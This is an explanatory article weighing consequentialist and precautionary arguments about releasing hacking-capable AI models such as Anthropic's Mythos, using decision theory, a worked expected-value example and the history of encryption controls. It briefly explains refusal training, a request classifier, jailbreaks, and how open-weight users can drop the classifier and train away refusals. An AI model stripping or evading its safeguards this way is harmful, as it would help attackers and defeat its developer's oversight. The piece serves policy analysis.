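# Consequentialist and precautionary framings of the risk from releasing highly capable AI models

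## What the two framings claim

A company that finishes training an artificial intelligence (AI) model has to decide who may use it. It can keep the model for its own staff, give access to selected customers, sell access to anyone with an account, or publish the model so that people can run it on their own computers. The choice affects public safety because the most capable models have skills that are also useful to attackers, especially in computer hacking. People who agree on how capable a model is still disagree about whether to release it, and much of the disagreement follows two lines of reasoning.

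In the consequentialist framing, people judge a release by its expected benefits and harms compared with the alternatives, and they count the benefits lost by withholding a model as a reason to release it. In the precautionary framing, a possible severe or irreversible harm justifies restriction before anyone has proven it, so whoever releases the model must show that it is safe. Both labels are descriptive, and the people quoted below do not apply either one to themselves. Critics sometimes use "precautionary" for an approach they oppose, as AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* does.

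### One model, two readings

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, is expert at finding flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of large technology firms, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*. A model of this kind reads a program's code, finds a mistake and writes an exploit, which is code that uses the mistake to break into a machine. Many such mistakes are zero-days, or flaws unknown to those who could fix them. A defender who learns of one can write a repair, called a patch, but an attacker can use it to break in.

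Someone reasoning from expected outcomes can argue that a restricted release definitely disadvantages the defenders it leaves out and protects people only briefly. Most people who maintain software will never be on a company's list of partners. Nolan reported that some security experts and open-source developers argued that the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos. Withholding the model protects people only while attackers have nothing similar, and Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the firm Aikido Security, told Nolan that it was naive to assume others could not soon replicate such results, if they had not already.

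The precautionary framing depends on how long repairs take. An attacker can use a flaw the day they find it, while a patch has to reach every machine that runs the program. The patch gap is the time between a flaw being fixed or made public and the fix reaching those machines. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers can use it to exploit flaws during that gap. Giving the makers of the most widely used software early access leaves fewer flaws open when the capability spreads. Excessive caution is also easier to correct, since a company can widen access the next month but may be unable to reverse a release that was too broad.

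This depends on a factual question, the offence-defence balance: whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and over what period. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than defending everything. They base this on the structure of the problem, not on measurements, and they call the overall balance unclear and contentious. They add that the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

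The security technologist Bruce Schneier, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center in *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026), said people should assume that rival leading models are at most a few months behind and open models less than a year behind. A consequentialist can take this as proof that withholding a model achieves little, while someone on the precautionary side would value the several months it allows for patching.

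### Stakes, defaults and burdens of proof

The consequentialist argument starts with the size of the benefits. In 2023 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called AI "the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface" and ranked it with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, according to InsideHook's *Bill Gates Is a Huge Fan of Artificial Intelligence*. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in an essay that his venture capital firm, a16z, published the same year, arguing that AI would not destroy the world and might save it. If claims like these are even roughly right, some benefits are lost every month that most people lack the best models, though the loss is hard to see because nobody can point to a discovery that did not happen.

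The default is therefore release. The AI Frontiers essay asks for "openness by default at the frontier". Anyone who wants to restrict a model then bears the burden of proof, so they must produce the evidence, and if it is unclear, the model is released. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that society will not understand advanced AI until someone builds it, so governments should not rush to regulate and should beware of rules that do more harm than the risks they address. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, June 2026) argues that restriction would damage education, innovation and competition with the dominant firms.

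In this framing, the evidence that counts is mostly harm that has already occurred, beyond what people could already do with other tools (marginal risk). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, applied this standard to GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that he considered a match for Mythos in hacking. More than a month after the model became available for anyone to download, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the people warning of disaster had made a falsifiable prediction that looked likely to be wrong. By 30 October, he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it, because disclosures of critical flaws had risen sharply (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Under this standard, people can correct a mistaken judgment that a release is safe, but only after the harm has begun.

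Precautionary reasoning begins with the worst plausible outcome. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said on 10 April 2026 that if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states "it would be an actual disaster"; Lambert collected the remark as an example of exaggeration. In July the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued against publishing leading models in a section title of TheZvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, where he called them unsafe and said that nothing can fix this. The default is therefore to hold a model back until someone has tested it, and the burden of proof lies with the developer. Measured ability and reasoned argument about misuse both count as evidence, since waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose.

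Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this position its clearest policy form on 10 June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that leading models should be tested and audited as airplanes are, and that authorities should block or reverse the release of any that fall short of high safety standards. His detailed proposal is weaker than the analogy. It would let the government block a model that it had determined, in light of an outside assessment, to present unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other dangers. The difference matters because an inconclusive test would keep a model off the market under the airplane rule, but not under a rule that requires a finding of unacceptable risk.

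### Two meanings of "consequentialist"

The word "consequentialist" can refer to two ideas here. One is that AI will have very large effects, and the other is the ethical view that people should judge acts by their outcomes. A person can hold either idea without the other.

Some support for open models is based on rights rather than outcomes. In his lecture slides *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert describes the free software movement as an ethical stance that users should control their own computing. Among the motives for open models, he lists the question of why anyone should get to control the world's most powerful technologies. Someone moved by that question believes that AI matters enormously, but their argument is about rights and would still hold despite some evidence that openness leads to worse results. Conversely, people can weigh harms against benefits for a technology of modest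 importance, as regulators do every day.

Agreeing that AI is highly consequential does not settle the policy either. Brookings published a 2026 address that called AI as consequential as the printing press to argue for competition and against control by a few firms. Amodei compares AI with both nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution, and supports mandatory testing. Makrehchi (2025) treats such comparisons as compatible in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, arguing that AI resembles nuclear technology in its irreversible global effects and the industrial revolution in its effect on work, while continuing fifty years of change in computing. People who doubt the hype can also want precaution. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus guessed that Mythos was less alarming than reported, but still argued in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*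 for government oversight of releases, because without it the public depends on the restraint of individual chief executives.

Consequentialist and precautionary thinkers both care about outcomes. They disagree about how to act when nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst outcomes, which is a question for formal decision rules.

### Forms of release and of oversight

Release is a ladder with several rungs, and so is oversight. The table pairs them by strictness.

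| Form of release | Who can use the model | Oversight of similar strictness | Framing that tends to favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Licensing: no release without a government permit | Precautionary, for the most dangerous models |
| Gated release, or trusted access | Vetted users or organisations | Outside testing, with a government power to block release | Precautionary |
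| Staged release | Wider groups in steps, with time between to watch for harm or prepare defences | Independent audits and compulsory incident reports | Either, with disputes over the length of the steps |
| General access through the developer's servers | Anyone with an account, whom the developer can monitor or cut off | Disclosure of safety procedures and test results | Consequentialist; precautionary once the safeguards have passed tests |
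| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | None specific to the model; the law deals with harmful uses | Consequentialist |

Real releases can combine approaches. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos but widened it in stages, adding 40 organisations to the launch partners in April and 150 more in June, as The Next Web reported. Z.ai planned to publish its GLM-5.3 model but first held it back for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a general rule that the degree of openness should depend on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

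The last step on the ladder, releasing the model's weights, is the largest. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. (Strictly, open source means that the developer also publishes the training data and code.) When a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can put safeguards around it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, described two of them to Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. Anthropic trained Fable, the public counterpart of Mythos, to refuse offensive requests, and placed a classifier in front of it, a simpler program that reads each request and cuts the connection if the request looks malicious. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give help that such safeguards are meant to block.

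Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the classifier and wear away the refusals with further training, and the developer can't recall the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, therefore looks for other chokepoints where governments could still act. Running a downloaded model can still require expensive hardware. In April 2026 Lambert guessed, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that a model of Mythos's size would need about a hundred high-end chips at some $10,000 a day. He warned against treating the figure as fact, but a cost of that order would stop a casual misuser and not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

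Proposals for oversight also differ in what the rules cover. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* favours rules on high-risk applications, where the harms are real and someone is liable. Amodei's proposal covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate the large developers themselves. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the US Congress had introduced by July 2026, combines approaches, with safety reports, an emergency shutdown power, and licensing only for firms with very large revenue and AI spending. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would instead avoid heavy rules in the short term while building up the government's ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear.

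### Where the camps cross

Amodei is the clearest example of someone who holds both views. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January, Amodei (2026) repeats his hope that AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, but says that the world is considerably closer to real danger than it was in 2023. He rejects "doomerism", a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. He asks governments to intervene as surgically as possible, since regulation can destroy economic value and coerce sceptics who may turn out to be right. He wrote that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed at the time, which puts the burden of proof on those who favour restriction.

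By June he thought the evidence had come, chiefly from Mythos, and he wanted binding tests before release. In the same June essay he took nearly the opposite position on medicines that AI helps to discover, where he worried more about slow regulators than about missed risks. So where he places the burden of proof depends on the evidence and the product. He also has a commercial interest in the outcome, and Nolan noted that some analysts dismissed limited releases as marketing.

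Several security experts take the attacks seriously but oppose restriction. Stamos organised an open letter in June 2026 asking the US government to reverse an order that had led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He thinks models became better than people at finding bugs during 2025 and that Mythos is probably the best of them, though "not the unbeatable cyber God that everybody makes it out to be". He argues that the capability is already widespread, so removing one model denies attackers little. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects attackers to use open models to find zero-days in secret and to run long frauds with little human help, and concludes that the debate should move beyond denying them access.

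Some people on each side share concerns associated with the other. Fortune (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer and prominent safety advocate, saw a problem of concentrated power in Mythos; the first firms to receive the model were all American. Lambert opposes any general ban on open models but concedes that hacking may be the red line past which publishing weights becomes "morally grey". Schneier distinguishes the right to use a model from the right to inspect it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls for independent audits, compulsory disclosure of performance figures and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, and says none of this requires making a model like Mythos widely available.

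## How each framing decides under uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) applies this distinction to AI in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. He doubts that anyone could justify putting the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years at 10% rather than 20%, 40% or 60%.

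Decisions about releasing a particular model are usually based on partial knowledge of its risk. Its developer can measure how well it writes exploits, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often that skill leads to one. For such cases, proponents of precaution have mostly borrowed their rules from environmental law, and consequentialists have borrowed theirs from economics.

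### The precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted in June 1992. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The principle does not specify how much governments must do, and the condition that measures be cost-effective leaves room to weigh costs against benefits.

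A stronger version came from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network published as *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It does not require the damage to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public. The participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove what harmed them.

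If a government applied the Rio wording to an AI model, it could demand safeguards before anyone had proved the model dangerous. Under the Wingspread wording, the developer would have to show that the model was safe before releasing it.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the Rio version as close to a truism but rejects the strong one as "literally paralyzing". He objects that every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. With Mythos, a wide release could help attackers, while a narrow one leaves most defenders without access. A rule that forbids any action with a possible serious harm would forbid both choices and every compromise between them. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at only part of the situation. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, fear the dangers that come easily to mind, and overlook the side effects of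 their own precautions.

The Wingspread statement already addresses part of his argument, since it requires people to examine all the alternatives, "including no action". But it gives no rule for choosing among them when each is dangerous.

Placing the burden of proof on the developer is easier to defend. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the developer would have to meet some agreed standard, and the dispute is over how high to set it. Critics sometimes assume that the developer would have to prove safety with absolute certainty, which is impossible, but the article calls this a misconception. Requiring a company to show that its product is safe also gives it a reason to test the product, which it may prefer not to do if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. This matters for AI because the developer controls access to an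 unreleased model and is often the only party able to test it. Some scholars would split the burden, so that regulators must first produce some evidence of a serious danger and the developer must then supply information about its product.

Precaution also comes in many degrees short of a ban. Sunstein reports the lawyer Richard Stewart's classification, which separates the bare claim that uncertainty should not block regulation from demands for a safety margin, for the best available protective technology, or for prohibition until an activity's proponents show that it poses no appreciable risk. Sunstein adds a version that requires only disclosure. California's and New York's transparency laws for AI developers resemble that version, and a licensing system resembles prohibition. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify disclosure,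 and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Supporters of both framings could accept that scale and still disagree about where a particular model belongs on it.

### When to plan for the worst case

Philosophers have tried to turn precaution into a rule that gives definite answers. Many start from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, this rule is too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

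The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting an argument by John Rawls, proposed in 2006 that people should follow maximin only when four conditions hold:

- They have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could lead to outcomes they find unacceptable.
- The outcomes they fear are realistic.

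Much of the dispute over releasing AI models is about the second condition, that society can do without the gains. Someone who expects AI to be as important as the personal computer cares a great deal about those gains. Sunstein raises this objection himself in his 2024 article: eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops met the conditions, and the philosopher Jon Elster argued for maximin in the case of nuclear power. Sunstein now finds both examples badly out of date. In each case, the judgment that society could do without the gains looks weaker now than it did then.

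The objection is weaker for a short restriction on one model. Holding back Mythos for several months delays access to one system, while older models remain on sale. Gardiner's second condition is much easier to meet for that delay than for a ban on advanced AI, so a person can consistently apply worst-case reasoning to the delay and reject it for the ban.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, offers a narrower fix that reserves worst-case precautions for catastrophes. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and risk differs from uncertainty. Only the third requires giving up ordinary calculation, while the first two explain why people who mean to calculate may do too little.

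The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the charge that precaution leads to paralysis. In his account, as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. Decision makers specify the kind of harm, how much they need to know about it, and the precaution to take. Their choices must also be proportional, which means passing two tests. The consistency test requires that the rule recommending a precaution not also condemn it. The efficiency test requires decision makers to choose the least costly of the precautions that remain.

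A precautionary rule for hacking might require that software makers get early access to a model whenever evaluations show that it can exploit zero-days in widely used programs. The rule would pass Steel's consistency test if early access did not create a comparable danger. Permanently withholding the model might fail that test, for example if attackers already had an equivalent model and defenders did not. Withholding would also fail the efficiency test if a few months of early access protected people equally well. Because Steel's tests require comparing alternatives, they bring precautionary reasoning much closer to consequentialist reasoning.

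*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule captures all the varied precautions people take in navigation. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends precaution on different grounds from Gardiner's, arguing that the best foundation is risk-avoidance, meaning that people should give worse scenarios extra weight even when they know the probabilities exactly. If that is right, better forecasts of AI misuse would not end the disagreement, because two people could accept the same forecast and weigh its worst outcome differently.

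### Expected value, options and extreme losses

The standard consequentialist method is to calculate expected value. An analyst lists the outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Benefits and harms go into the same sum, so the method has no default for or against release. Its weakness is that someone has to supply the probabilities, and it is easy to leave out harms that nobody can quantify.

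A result from economics shows that consequentialist reasoning can still lead to cautious conclusions. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a natural area and building on it. Building is irreversible, while a planner who preserves the area can still build later. A planner who expects to learn more about the area's value, but compares only the average benefits and costs of each choice, will build too readily because the comparison leaves out the value of being able to act on that new information. Economists call this the option value of waiting, and it applies even to a planner who is not averse to risk.

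Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, like building on undeveloped land, whereas a developer can end access through its own servers at any time. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) distinguishes option value, which depends on learning something, from the idea that some losses are distinctive in kind, which does not. A developer that waits six months without running tests or helping anyone to patch gives up the benefits of earlier release without using the option it kept open. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if attackers exploit a flaw that a wider group of defenders would have found.

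Writing about climate change in 2009, Martin Weitzman identified a problem with calculating expected losses. When a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes remain fairly likely, very large losses can dominate the expected value. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 10, a 1% chance of losing 100, a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as the analyst includes larger disasters. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times rarer, the total would settle at about 1.1. Weitzman argued that when the tail is fat enough, the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends mostly on the largest loss the analyst includes, and very little on the well-understood outcomes in the middle.

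His fellow economist William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special assumptions, including that there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be. With AI, the benefits may have a fat tail too. Winter and Bullock doubt that the potential risks are "more infinite" than the potential benefits, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both tails are unlimited, the calculation has no answer. An analyst then has to cap the extremes, and the answer depends largely on where the caps are set.

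### A worked example

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative and do not estimate the effects of any real model. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 100 and has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000. The developer can release it now, release it after a delay, or never release it. The delay costs 10, and defenders use the time to cut the expected loss by 60%. The expected values are:

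- release now: 100 − 10,000p
- delay: 90 − 4,000p
- never release: 0

Releasing now is better than delaying if 100 − 10,000p is greater than 90 − 4,000p. That simplifies to 6,000p < 10, so p must be below about 0.17%. Delaying is better than never releasing if 90 − 4,000p is greater than 0, so p must be below 2.25%. The developer should therefore release now if p is below about 0.17%, delay if p is between 0.17% and 2.25%, and withhold the model if p is higher.

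| Probability of catastrophe | Release now | Delay | Never release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 86 | 0 | Release now |
| 0.5% | 50 | 70 | 0 | Delay |
| 1% | 0 | 50 | 0 | Delay |
| 2% | −100 | 10 | 0 | Delay |
| 3% | −200 | −30 | 0 | Never release |

Without the option of delay, the developer would release at probabilities below 1% and withhold above it. With that option, delay is the best choice over a wide range on both sides of 1%. Delay is best at some probabilities whenever it removes a larger share of the expected loss than of the benefit. Here it removes 60% of the loss and only 10% of the benefit. If it removed only 10% of the loss, it would never be the best choice, so the argument for a staged release depends on what defenders can do during the delay.

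The developer does not need an exact value for p. If it knows only that p lies between 0.3% and 2%, delay is the best choice throughout that range. Sunstein recommends similar reasoning, called breakeven analysis, when regulators can put limits on their uncertainty. The method is less useful if credible experts' estimates run from 0.05% to 5%, because each of the three options is best in some part of that range. The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the loss from the catastrophe were 100,000, every threshold would fall to a tenth of its former value, and the developer should release at once only if p is below about 0.017%.

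The same example can show the option value of delay. Suppose the delay allows a perfect test of whether releasing this model would cause the catastrophe. The developer releases the model only if the test shows that it is safe, for an expected value of 90(1 − p). At a probability of 0.5%, that is 89.55, compared with 50 for releasing at once. If nobody learns anything from the delay and it doesn't help defenders, releasing afterward has an expected value of 90 − 10,000p, which is always 10 less than releasing at once.

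Someone following maximin ignores p and compares only the worst outcomes, which are −9,900 for releasing now (the benefit minus the loss) and 0 for never releasing. They would withhold the model even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, provided they regarded it as realistic. If delay makes the catastrophe less likely but no less severe, its worst outcome is −9,910, slightly worse than that of releasing now. Strangely, a developer that had ruled out permanent withholding would then have to release at once, even though waiting would reduce the probability of catastrophe. Risk-avoidance works better here because it takes p into account. A person who gave the catastrophe twice its normal weight would compare 100 − 20,000p with 0 and set the threshold between releasing now and never releasing at 0.5% instead of 1%.

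Withholding the model could also be dangerous, because defenders without it might miss a flaw that leads to an equally harmful attack. If the probability of that attack is q, and releasing the model now or after the delay would prevent it, then never releasing has a value of −10,000q, and immediate release is better whenever p is less than 1% plus q. If q is 0.5%, immediate release is better than permanent withholding when p is below 1.5%, and delayed release is better than permanent withholding when p is below 3.5%.

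The worst outcome of withholding is now −10,000, slightly worse than the −9,900 from releasing. A person following maximin therefore switches from withholding to immediate release, however small q is, to improve the worst case by 100. This illustrates Sunstein's objection that looking only at the worst case gives no useful guidance when both choices could end in catastrophe.

### If someone else will release it anyway

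Developers often defend a release by saying that a competitor will soon offer the same thing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an equivalent model whatever this developer does. If the rival does, the public gets the benefit and the danger anyway, so the developer's choice matters only in the other 20% of cases. The expected value its release adds is 0.2 × (100 − 10,000p), or 20 − 2,000p. The benefit and the expected harm shrink by the same proportion, so the decision matters less but release is no more justified, and the threshold between releasing now and never releasing is still 1%.

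The result is the same if the rival responds to what the developer does. If the developer's restraint lowers the chance of a rival release from 80% to 50%, the developer's decision affects half of the total benefit and harm instead of a fifth. Benefit and harm still change in proportion, so the threshold stays at 1%.

To use "others will do it" as an argument for release, the developer has to show that a rival's release would reduce the added harm by a larger proportion than the added benefit. This could be true if the rival's model had no safeguards, because attackers would use that one while defenders gained from having both. If the added harm fell by 80% and the added benefit by only half, the value of releasing would be 50 − 2,000p, and the threshold would rise to 2.5%. But existing models might already meet most lawful needs, while this one would be the first whose weights attackers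 could download. If the added benefit fell by 80% and the added harm by half, the value would be 20 − 5,000p, and the threshold would drop to 0.4%. Marginal risk covers only the added harm, so the developer also needs to estimate the marginal benefit.

Competition can also distort a developer's view of delay. Suppose its release would add an expected benefit of only 20, but it still counts the full loss of 10 from waiting because customers would go to the rival. The value of delay becomes 10 − 800p, and waiting is best only when p is between about 0.83% and 1.25%. This range is much narrower than before, although defenders still need as much time.

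### The most optimistic developer decides

When several developers could release a model, the outcome depends on whichever of them is most willing to do so. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their scenario, the members of a group share the same goals, and any one of them can take an action that affects everyone. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the action's value. If one person's estimate is too high, that person acts even if the others hold back, so the action happens more often than it should.

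The chance of a harmful release rises with the number of developers who can each release a model. Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. With one developer, the chance of a harmful release is 20%, but with five whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

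The three philosophers recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others think. Developers could share their evidence, agree to follow a majority, or let a common authority decide. If they cannot communicate, each can ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour. The same advice helps bidders at an auction, where the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize's value.

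The argument is strongest for open weights, because a single release is enough to make them available and nobody can undo it. It is weaker when developers use the same tests, since they may all make the same mistake and their agreement then proves little. It is also weaker when their interests differ. A company may oppose a rival's release because it wants the market for itself, which makes its objection poor evidence of danger. The paper also acknowledges the opposite problem, in which every member of a group has to cooperate for a project to succeed, so the most pessimistic member can stop something worthwhile. A licensing system that required several agencies to approve each model would prevent one developer from deciding on a release alone, but it would create this second problem.

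Bostrom extends the worry about single actors in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physics had allowed people to make nuclear weapons at home from common materials. Among billions, a few would have used them, and no ordinary police force could have stopped them all.

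Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, such devastation will eventually become extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, no authority can reliably make all states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom considers restricting dangerous technologies, developing protective ones first, and much stronger policing and global government, including constant surveillance. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he accepts that surveillance on that scale could entrench a tyranny.

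That concession is also the main objection to his remedy. A government powerful enough to prevent every attack could itself cause an irreversible catastrophe, so restriction also carries a large q. Winter and Bullock make a similar point about emergency powers over AI. They think the US government abused powers designed for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute, although a government might need such powers in a real emergency. They also argue that a richer society with more access to intelligence will be better able to prevent disasters, so progress may lower the overall risk. The urn analogy omits this effect unless some white balls protect people from the black ones. It gives a reason to want some way of stopping releases, but it can't help decide which models to stop, because nobody knows a ball's colour in advance.

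### *Radical Optionality* as a third position

In their essay *Radical Optionality: Governing Transformative AI Under Uncertainty* (April 2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI try to avoid choosing between the two framings. In a talk at Harvard a year earlier, they placed their approach between sceptics who think governments know too little to act and others who want detailed rules at once.

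The argument assumes that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that its capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain, that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight will take years.

They answer people who would leave AI to the market by pointing to the size of AI's effects. Free-market critics may be right that governments overregulated nuclear power, they write, but almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. Anyone who expects AI to have comparable military importance should therefore expect some regulation, and people who want none are tacitly assuming that AI will be less powerful than its enthusiasts claim. On this argument, the usual consequentialist premise that AI matters enormously is a reason for governments to prepare.

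They reject a hard precautionary principle because restriction might do more harm than the risk it addresses. They find the argument from infinite harm sound in theory but unclear in practice, since authoritarian states would probably continue their research if democracies stopped. They also doubt that officials can write good rules for technology they do not yet understand. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. Personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete.

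Winter and Bullock propose instead that governments spend heavily on preparation. Developers would report test results and security measures to a government office and publish the less sensitive information. Independent auditors would check their claims, and the law would protect employees who report serious dangers. Governments would hire more experts, expand their own testing of models, and help companies guard model weights against theft. They could also write conditional rules that take effect only after a specified event. Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies would be small. A reporting rule proposed under President Biden, for example, would have required about five firms to send one email every few months. Because the stakes are so high, they would accept a 95% chance that the money for a given measure is wasted.

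In the worked example, most of these measures would help a government estimate p and act on the result, which supporters of both framings have reason to want. In *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, endorsed all the recommendations and said he had advocated many of them himself. His support shows that at least one leader of a company facing such rules finds them tolerable, though he is not a neutral judge of how strict they should be.

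*Radical Optionality* is less neutral about what to do while the evidence is unclear. Winter and Bullock prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually, though not always, brought a net benefit. They would avoid heavy regulation for now, so developers could keep releasing models unless a government found a reason to intervene. Bullock (2026) restated this position in July, contrasting it with rules that would restrict models until developers had adequately proved them safe. Their position on the burden of proof is therefore closer to the consequentialist framing, and it includes more public money for gathering the proof.

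Its treatment of time is also incomplete. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours keeping an irreversible choice open, but waiting affects regulation and release differently. A government that delays regulation can still regulate later, but it cannot withhold a model whose weights someone has already published. Winter and Bullock address theft, arguing that a developer with secure weights can delay a release until suitable protections are in place, but security doesn't stop a developer from choosing to publish. They acknowledge this gap in the law when they discuss whistleblowers, noting that releasing a model as capable as Mythos to the public without warning would probably have been legal and might have done significant harm.

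## From encryption controls to open-weight models, 1990s to 2024

Programmers and governments argued about publishing dangerous software long before anyone could download an AI model. Both sides of the AI debate still cite four of those disputes, over encryption, the disclosure of software flaws, ready-made attack tools and the export of spyware. In each, supporters of restrictions pointed to what attackers might do, and opponents asked how much of it attackers could already do.

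### Four disputes about dangerous software

Until the late 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, and the government readily approved mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number used to scramble and unscramble a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, compared with more than 10³⁸ for the 128-bit keys sold to Americans.

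Officials feared that criminals and hostile governments would hide their messages from American police and intelligence agencies. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann gave away an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then, a researcher in France had broken one of Netscape's 40-bit export keys in about eight days. The government moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000.

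Part of the feared harm occurred, since police now regularly encounter messages they cannot read. But strong encryption also made online banking and shopping safe, and foreign programmers could write it regardless of American law. The controls themselves did some damage, because many servers continued for years to accept the weak keys designed for export, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

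Critics of the US government's restrictions on AI models in 2026 have compared them to the encryption controls of the 1990s. The comparison holds in that anyone can copy model weights across a border, as they could with PGP. It is weaker in two ways. Encryption mainly protects the person using it, whereas someone can use a model that writes exploits to attack other people. And a competent programmer could rebuild PGP from published mathematics, while few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model.

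The dispute over software flaws was about when to disclose them. In the 1990s, software makers ignored many researchers who reported flaws, so some researchers began posting the details publicly, a practice known as full disclosure. This put pressure on the makers, but attackers could also use the details. Most of the field settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a deadline. Google's Project Zero team, for example, has usually allowed 90 days.

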